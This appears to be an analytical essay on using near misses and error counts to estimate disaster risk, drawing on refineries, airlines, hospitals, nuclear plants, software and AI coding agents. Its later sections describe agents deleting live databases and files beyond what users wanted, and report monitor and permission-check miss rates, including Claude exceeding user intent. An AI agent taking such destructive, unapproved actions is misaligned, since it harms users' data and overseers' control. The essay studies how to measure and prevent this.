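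Warning signs are easier to recognize after an explosion than before it. Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* describes a union survey in which 90% of the 51 refineries that responded had at least one hazardous condition like those at Texas City. Very few of them had a disaster on that scale, so these conditions could be used to identify a dangerous refinery but not to tell when it was about to explode.

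People outside BP also relied too heavily on the injury rate. CBS News reported the board's finding that the federal workplace regulator had concentrated its inspections on sites with many injuries and paid less attention to rare catastrophes. Even after the disaster, an adviser to the American Petroleum Institute answered the union by pointing out that refineries had 1.1 recorded injuries per 100 workers in 2008, compared with 5 in all manufacturing. The comparison may well be accurate, but it is little help in judging the risk of explosions.

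In 2010 the industry adopted a standard for measuring process safety separately. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that the standard sorts the measures into four tiers, two suitable for national public reporting and two for use within each plant. BP now tracks fires, leaks and overdue inspections.

### Airlines had more incidents and fewer deaths

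Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether small events predicted disasters at airlines, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured an airline's risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

Q = V / N

N is the number of flights. V is the sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers killed, so a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2.

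They then compared each major US airline's Q with its rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. All four correlations were negative, whereas they would have been positive if these events foretold deaths.

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

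These figures are weak evidence that incidents and deaths are unrelated. There were few major airlines, and in a sample of ten, say, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. Deaths were also too rare to show which airlines were safer. From 1987 to 1996, the seven largest established airlines and their defunct rivals had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights. USAir accounted for more than half of the total V, but there was an 11% chance of a result that lopsided even if all the airlines were equally safe. If they were equally safe, no measure could have predicted which would have the most deaths.

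The trend over time is more persuasive. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. Anyone who assumed a fixed ratio between the two would have overestimated the later risk of death sixfold.

One possible reason is that airlines began to report more of what went wrong. The number of reports depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them, so a careful airline can look worse than a careless one. By contrast, the Baker panel found that BP's refineries probably underreported near misses.

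#### Very safe systems

In 2001, the safety researcher René Amalberti offered a deeper reason, which Elvik examined using Norwegian railways. According to Elvik's summary, when a system becomes very safe, its accidents are few and have little in common, so people can learn little from them. People turn to incident reports instead, but incidents may not be a good guide to the accidents that remain.

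Suppose engineers have designed an aircraft so that only certain combinations of three faults can bring it down. If there are 100 kinds of minor fault, there are 161,700 possible combinations of three. Reports could show exactly how often each fault occurs without showing which combinations are deadly.

Amalberti also thought systems stop getting safer once the risk of disaster reaches about 1 in 10 million per trip or operation. Aviation has since done better. In the safest group of countries, which includes the United States, China and EU members, one passenger died for every 33.1 million boardings from 2008 to 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020).

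#### The best evidence for the skeptics

The long decline in the risk of dying on a flight is the best evidence that people can prevent rare disasters by learning from ordinary errors. On US airlines, the risk of death per flight fell from 1 in 2.3 million in 1967–1976 to 1 in 10.6 million in the following decade, according to a study by Barnett and Mary Higgins cited in Reason magazine's *Safe Passage* (1990). In rich countries, the risk has halved about every ten years since jets came into use (Barnett (2015)). Insurance Journal reported that the most recent improvement was closer to threefold.

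Over the same period, airlines and regulators built large incident databases, began to analyze flight recorders routinely and let staff report errors confidentially without punishment. The timing does not prove that these programs caused the decline, because aircraft and training improved too. But Barnett and Wang, who rejected incident counts as a measure of current safety, still wanted safety staff to learn whatever they could from every incident.

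The two positions are compatible. An incident can reveal a fault that engineers then remove, even if the number of incidents doesn't indicate how safe the airline is. Likewise, AI developers could learn a great deal from small mistakes without being able to estimate the risk of catastrophe by counting them.

But aviation also learned from crashes, and that took a long time. If the risk halves every ten years, reducing it a thousandfold takes about a century. At the faster recent pace, it would take about 63 years. The industry could learn this way because even after a terrible crash, nearly everyone in the world was still alive and people could study what went wrong.

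### Medication errors and the last person to check

In hospitals, researchers can see directly which errors people catch. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995) followed all 4,031 adult admissions to 11 units in two hospitals over six months. For every 100 admissions, medicines caused about 6.5 injuries, of which about 1.8 were preventable. None of the preventable injuries was fatal, but a fifth were life-threatening, according to a summary of the work by Bates, Cullen and Laird (1995).

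Bates and colleagues also found that staff intercepted 48% of errors in ordering a medicine but none of the errors in giving it to the patient. A pharmacist or nurse can question a doctor's order, but usually nobody is left to check when a nurse gives the wrong dose. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of 52 studies, calls this step the last barrier before an error reaches the patient. In most of those studies, researchers observed staff at work, and the median error rate was 10.5%.

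If the selection argument is right, errors at this last step should make up a larger share of the harm than of the original mistakes, and the figures fit. Ordering errors led to 56% of the preventable injuries and administration errors to 34%. If staff had intercepted no ordering errors, and the ones they caught would have done as much harm as the ones they missed, there would have been about 108 injuries from ordering for every 34 from administration. Interception reduced the 108 to 56, which raised administration's share of the combined injuries from 24% to 38%.

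But ordering errors did more harm, even though staff caught nearly half of them. A kind of error that people often correct can still cause the most injuries if it is common or dangerous enough.

Errors made early in a process can be harder to catch than later ones. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events among hospitalized children in West Ethiopia* reports that staff intercepted 20 of 235 ordering errors (8.5%) but 15 of 21 dispensing errors (71%). Later stages give more chances to catch an early error only if the people working at those stages check for that kind of error.

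#### Near misses from a badly designed screen

A later study by Bates, Teich, Lee and colleagues followed a hospital's use of computerized ordering. The results, reproduced in *Medication errors (other than missed dose errors)* as rates per 1,000 days of patient care, show that a count of near misses can be a poor guide to harm.

| | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
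| Potentially harmful errors that staff intercepted | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Potentially harmful errors that reached a patient but did no harm | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Injuries from medicines | 14.7 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

By period 2, intercepted errors had nearly quadrupled, but injuries had fallen by more than a quarter. In period 3, intercepted errors almost disappeared, while injuries fell only slightly.

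Wrong doses of potassium chloride apparently accounted for most of the rise, making up 77 of the 82 intercepted errors in period 1 and 101 of the 106 in period 2. The hospital redesigned the screens doctors used to order the drug, and the errors stopped.

The potassium chloride error also made the correction rate look better. Excluding errors that injured someone, staff caught 106 of 107 potentially harmful errors in period 2 (99%). Excluding the potassium chloride errors as well, they caught five of six (83%). Six errors are too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows how one frequent, easily caught mistake can dominate an average.

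### Fewer nuclear accidents, but still extreme ones

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that accidents in nuclear power had become less frequent while extreme losses persisted.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) describes how heavy the tail is. It fits the damage from nuclear accidents to a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident does at least x dollars of damage is proportional to:

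x^(−α)

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The paper's estimate for nuclear accidents is about 0.4, compared with 1 in the earlier insurance example. At that value, about 40% of accidents above a given cost are at least ten times that cost, so each tenfold range of cost contributes about four times as much to the total damage as the range below it. The single worst accident can be expected to account for about 60% of all the damage.

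With a tail like this, fewer accidents need not mean fewer disasters. Suppose an industry cuts its accidents from ten a year to one, but α falls from 1 to 0.4. Accidents at least 1,000 times the minimum size would go from one every 100 years to about one every 16. These figures are invented, but they show how a tenfold drop in accidents could hide a sixfold rise in disasters.

The paper also finds that the largest accidents are worse than even this distribution predicts. It calls them "dragon kings" and suggests that once a release of radiation passes some threshold, it can escalate uncontrollably into a disaster. If so, small accidents stay small because the runaway process never starts, and studying their sizes would reveal little about that process.

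The data behind these conclusions are uncertain. Costly accidents are rare, and the estimate of the tail depends heavily on the few largest. Assigning a dollar value to each accident is difficult when the damage includes abandoned land, and the same release costs far more near a city than in a remote area. The apparent trend in frequency could also be misleading if the share of minor accidents that operators report has changed over the years. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that fewer accidents must mean proportionally fewer disasters, but too limited to forecast the next disaster.

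### Software that failed while handling an ordinary error

The closest older parallel to AI agents is large-scale software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They randomly sampled 198 of the thousands of serious failures that users had reported, and classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

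The designers had expected individual parts to fail and had written code to deal with it. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the system detected an error that need not have been serious, but this code handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other failures involved such a mistake.

These percentages imply that failures involving faulty error handling were much more likely to be catastrophic than other failures. Of the roughly 82 such failures in the sample, 44 were catastrophic (54%), compared with four of the roughly 116 others (about 3%).

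Many of the faults were simple. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In one HBase failure, the system removed its record of an old section of a table before creating the new sections. When an error interrupted the second step, the program logged "split failed" and carried on, and the data was lost. In another case, a programmer had written "TODO" in place of the code to handle a rare restart. The restart later disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines.

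Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests or careful review of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also built Aspirator, a tool that searches code for three common patterns and would have caught the faults behind more than 30% of these failures. In nine systems that developers had already checked with other tools, Aspirator found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. The developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

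Counting ordinary errors would have been much less useful. Most failures left an explicit message in the logs, but a typical failure produced 824 log messages even in a minimal test. And 77% of the failures needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order. Very safe aircraft have the same problem with combinations of events.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample contains only failures and leaves out the times when the software handled an error correctly. Their data show that faulty error handling makes a failure much more likely to be catastrophic, but not how often error handling fails.

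### What made small errors informative

These cases differ most clearly in whether the small event could have become the large one. A release of vapor from the drum at Texas City would have become an explosion if there had been more liquid and a running engine, but a fall on the stairs could not have become an explosion under any circumstances. The same test works for a single medication error or a line of faulty code, without anyone knowing the ratio of small events to disasters.

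A small error that shares a cause with a disaster can help prevent it only if somebody investigates the error and has the authority to fix what they find. BP's managers had years of warnings about Texas City, but knew them mainly as items in audits and plans. But the hospital with the potassium chloride problem changed its screens.

A count of small errors is informative only if they share causes with the large ones, people report them at a steady rate, and the mix of causes stays roughly the same. Reporting may not have been steady at US airlines, and the mix of causes changed at the hospital with the badly designed screens. Even a perfect count could mislead where it takes a runaway process or a rare combination of circumstances to turn a small event into a large one, as it may in nuclear power and aviation. Analysts who want a number have to use near-miss methods to estimate how close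 each event came to disaster.

### How far AI agents meet these conditions

Some of the best-known agent failures do share causes with smaller errors. Shortly before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume in the same way. Excessive access that lets an agent delete a test database, with little harm, can also let it delete a live one. Small errors are good warnings of such losses, and a developer can prevent both by limiting the agent's access.

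Several of these failures also resemble those that Yuan and colleagues studied. A login problem led an agent to destroy PocketOS's database, a failed command led one to destroy a user's files, and a full disk led one to destroy the only copy of an experiment. A careful person would have handled each of these ordinary faults safely.

Developers could therefore test agents the way Yuan and colleagues recommend testing software, by causing faults and checking what happens next. For example, they could expire a password, fill a disk or remove a folder. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, but their study mainly measured whether the agents still completed their tasks. A test for disasters would also have to check what the agent damaged along the way.

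Errors by AI agents are in some ways easier to learn from than errors in refineries and hospitals. Software can record every command an agent runs, so investigators don't have to depend on people's memories or opinions. Many customers also use the same model, so one customer's small error may reveal a fault that affects them all. A single update could then fix it everywhere, whereas aviation needed decades to spread some of its lessons across airlines and countries.

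Counts of agent errors are less promising as predictors of disasters. No confidential reporting system like aviation's covers most agents, and public collections leave out errors that nobody noticed or publicized. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the ratio of small errors to large ones could change before anyone had enough data to measure it. *ERRORQUAKE* provides the most direct evidence so far, and its forecasts from minor errors were usually too low.

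The errors that worry DeepMind's researchers most may meet the fewest conditions. If an AI system helped scientists make a dangerous organism that everyone believed was harmless, the cause would be a gap in scientific knowledge. That gap does not cause deleted files or wrong refunds, so those errors belong to B in the formula. Some smaller laboratory errors might belong to A, such as a design that turned out to be more toxic than the AI system predicted, but only if the laboratory tested for toxicity and reported the result. Without such cases, the danger belongs to E, and people could eliminate every minor error their agents make without reducing it.

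## How near misses can be turned into estimates

Analysts can weight each error by how close it came to disaster, instead of counting every error equally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted this approach after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates the chance that each reported event would have damaged a reactor's core.

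### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) divides the work into three stages. The Idaho National Laboratory compares plant operators' event reports with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and rules out about 85% of the reports. An analyst then checks the rest, often with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions. Events that could still be serious get a detailed study.

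For the detailed study, analysts use a computer model of the plant that links possible faults to the safety systems that should contain them. They match the model to the event by marking whatever failed as failed. They leave the systems that worked with their usual chance of failing, since those systems might not work next time. They also allow for repairs the staff could have made. They then use the model to calculate the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong, which is called the conditional probability of core damage.

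Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and if it does, the staff have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The event's score is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. If both generators had been available, and their failures were independent, the score would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 25,000.

When equipment is out of action but nothing happens that requires it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. They also look for faults that overlapped. For example, a generator that fails a monthly test may have been broken for the whole month. If the plant's only other generator was under maintenance for five of those days, the plant may have had no working generator during that time.

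An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. The highest score on the NRC's list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems.

### Adding up the scores

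Adding the scores gives a rough estimate of how many disasters to expect from a set of events like these. Three near misses with scores of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 add up to 0.111 expected disasters. A thousand trivial errors, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster, add up to only 0.0001, less than a thousandth as much.

Real scores are also very uneven. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Their average risk was about 67 times the average of the other 72.

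Adding up near-miss scores can overestimate the number of disasters if analysts score each event after seeing which barriers failed. Suppose 1,000 errors each meet two barriers that fail independently 10% of the time. The expected number of disasters is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10. In about 900 cases the first barrier holds, and each gets a score of 0.01, which adds up to 9. In about 90 cases the first barrier fails and the second holds, and each gets a score of 0.1, which adds another 9. The total is 18, almost twice the expected number of disasters. Scoring all 1,000 errors before either barrier acts would give the right total, but it would not show which events came closest to disaster. Near-miss scores are therefore better for comparing events than for forecasting the exact number of disasters.

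A near-miss score also differs from a severity score. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI judge rate the severity of errors in agents' records from 0 to 10. An agent that deletes an empty test database might get a low rating because it did no harm. But if the same password opened the live database, the deletion could have been a very near miss.

### Missing paths and missing events

The scores are only as good as the models used to calculate them. Most of the NRC's plant models don't include fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though the worst near miss on the NRC's list was a fire inside a plant. Analysts have to judge those risks separately, using other documents.

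A low score can still be an important warning. In September 1977 a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an event the NRC scores at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the core was damaged.

Analysts also can't score an event that nobody notices or reports. Plants don't usually report the failure of a single part of a safety system if it has a backup, so analysts can miss two such failures that overlapped. The operator of the Waterford plant in Louisiana filed no event report for a generator failure that was one of the ten precursors from 2024. The NRC identified it through an inspection finding.

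Analysts could score many agent errors in the same way. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the main remaining barrier to permanent loss was the hosting company's offsite copy. If such copies failed 5% of the time (an invented figure), the chance of permanent loss would have been about 5%. That score would apply to the loss of one company's data, and the chance of a catastrophe would be far smaller.

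Nobody has a comparable model for the worst mistakes an AI system could make. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is harder for AI systems, because they do many kinds of work in changing settings and their output can hide their errors. One adaptation of the method therefore guides analysts through an AI system's abilities and what it can affect, and gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

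Jackson and colleagues focus on misuse and loss of control, but some of the problems they describe also apply to honest mistakes. Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related. If two barriers tend to fail together but analysts treat them as independent, a near miss will look much safer than it was.

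### Planting errors to measure correction

Near-miss analysis is mainly useful for estimating k, the chance that an uncorrected error causes a disaster. Testers can estimate c, the chance that people correct an error, by planting known errors and recording how many the supervisors catch and how quickly. They can measure this separately for errors grouped by speed, visibility and reversibility. They have to simulate dangerous actions, so that no harm results if a supervisor approves one.

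A test should include a much higher share of dangerous errors than ordinary work does. If only 1% of errors are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 errors contains about ten dangerous ones. Supervisors who catch half of dangerous errors on average could easily catch anywhere from two to eight of those ten. With 500 dangerous errors in the test, the estimated catch rate would usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate.

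The table combines results from planted errors with near-miss scores. All its figures are invented.

| Kind of error | Errors a year | Planted errors caught | Chance of disaster if uncorrected | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, visible, reversible | 100,000 | 198 of 200 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Fast, visible, irreversible | 500 | 120 of 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Slow, hidden, irreversible | 200 | 20 of 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.18 |

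The average correction rate is 98.6%. Ordinary errors make up 72% of the errors that escape correction but only 0.05% of the expected disasters. Hidden errors cause 90% of the expected disasters, so this organization should work on hidden errors first.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones people have missed. If staff find 20 hidden errors in a year but catch only 10% of similar planted ones, there were probably about 200 hidden errors in total, of which staff missed about 180. Timing the catches also gives the average response time that the response-window model needs.

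Very high correction rates are hard to prove by planting errors. If supervisors catch all 200 planted errors, their miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. To show that they correct 99.99% of dangerous errors, as in the skeptic's example, they would have to catch about 30,000 in a row. A test that long is feasible for an automated check but not for a person.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

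Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

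People caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check caught 937, or 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Each command was shown on the screen and would not run until the tester approved it, so testers had time to read it. These should have been among the easiest dangerous errors to stop, yet testers missed 86% of them, probably because approving requests had become a habit. They rejected the dangerous commands more often than the 3% of requests that users normally reject, so they may have taken some extra care, but far too little to support the skeptics' claim that protection rises with the stakes.

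The results also show that two barriers can miss the same errors. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Someone who used the testers' average of 13.6% to predict how often they would catch what the check missed would have overestimated the rate by a factor of more than two.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with their own data at risk. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it used the test to justify making the automated check the default. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

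### When planted errors are too easy

Testers tend to plant errors they already know how to describe, which may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions by searching a database, along with checks that hold back doubtful answers. Four simple automatic checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI model actually produced. The paper concludes that planted errors make detection look better than it is.

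*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar gap for an earlier version of Anthropic's automated check, which missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The two sets involved different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole gap. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

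*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used requests written to leave the scope or risk unclear. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not examine some of the agent's file edits.

Testers can make planted errors more realistic by copying real ones, but they can copy only errors that someone noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases, for example, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

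Omissions may be especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the seven planted errors that no AI system found were all omissions, where the tester had deleted information from a scientific paper. The systems found each inserted error, such as a false statement, at least once. A test with no omissions would have suggested that the systems together could catch everything.

### What tests by type of error have found

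Several studies from 2026 report results separately for different kinds or sizes of error, which is closer to the evidence required for the selection argument than a single average is. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, almost every AI system also caught more errors as they became more blatant.

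These results support the skeptics' view that people notice large errors more easily, but the experts still missed 45% of the largest ones. An error that could kill someone, such as a wrong decimal point in a drug dose, can also be easy to overlook.

*EverydayBench* (2026) tested whether an automated judge could catch 472 errors planted in AI systems' written work. The judge caught 97% of swapped citations when the replacement came from a different website, 89% when it came from the same site, and 86% of altered figures. It also raised false alarms on 12% of the unaltered work. This could be a serious problem, because people who see many false alarms may start to ignore correct ones.

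None of these studies compares fast errors with slow ones, or reversible errors with irreversible ones. They provide some evidence about visibility, but much less about the other two properties in the selection argument.

### What companies must report

Near-miss analysis needs a steady supply of reports, and AI has no widely used system for collecting them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) contrasts this with older high-risk industries, which routinely look for near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the OECD's definition of an incident covers only actual harm.

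Automated monitors don't report every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Laws mostly require reports after serious harm. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't include near misses.

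California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. It covers one kind of event even if no one is harmed, which is when an AI system deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A mistake that almost caused a catastrophe but involved no deception would not qualify.

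*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies report near misses to the government, as companies in other security-critical industries do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, along with a database of voluntary, anonymous reports modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity would encourage companies to admit mistakes that never became public.

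### Whether developers publish correction rates by severity

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published the share of real errors it corrects at each level of severity, though Anthropic and OpenAI have published some related figures.

Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A score of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. These figures measure how often serious harm got through in flagged sessions, but nobody can calculate a correction rate from them without also knowing how many serious errors someone stopped.

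OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level, which is for serious misalignment. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor catches hidden errors.

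A developer could fill much of this gap without revealing customers' data. It could plant errors at each level of severity, then publish how many it planted, how many its staff and automated checks caught, and how long they took.
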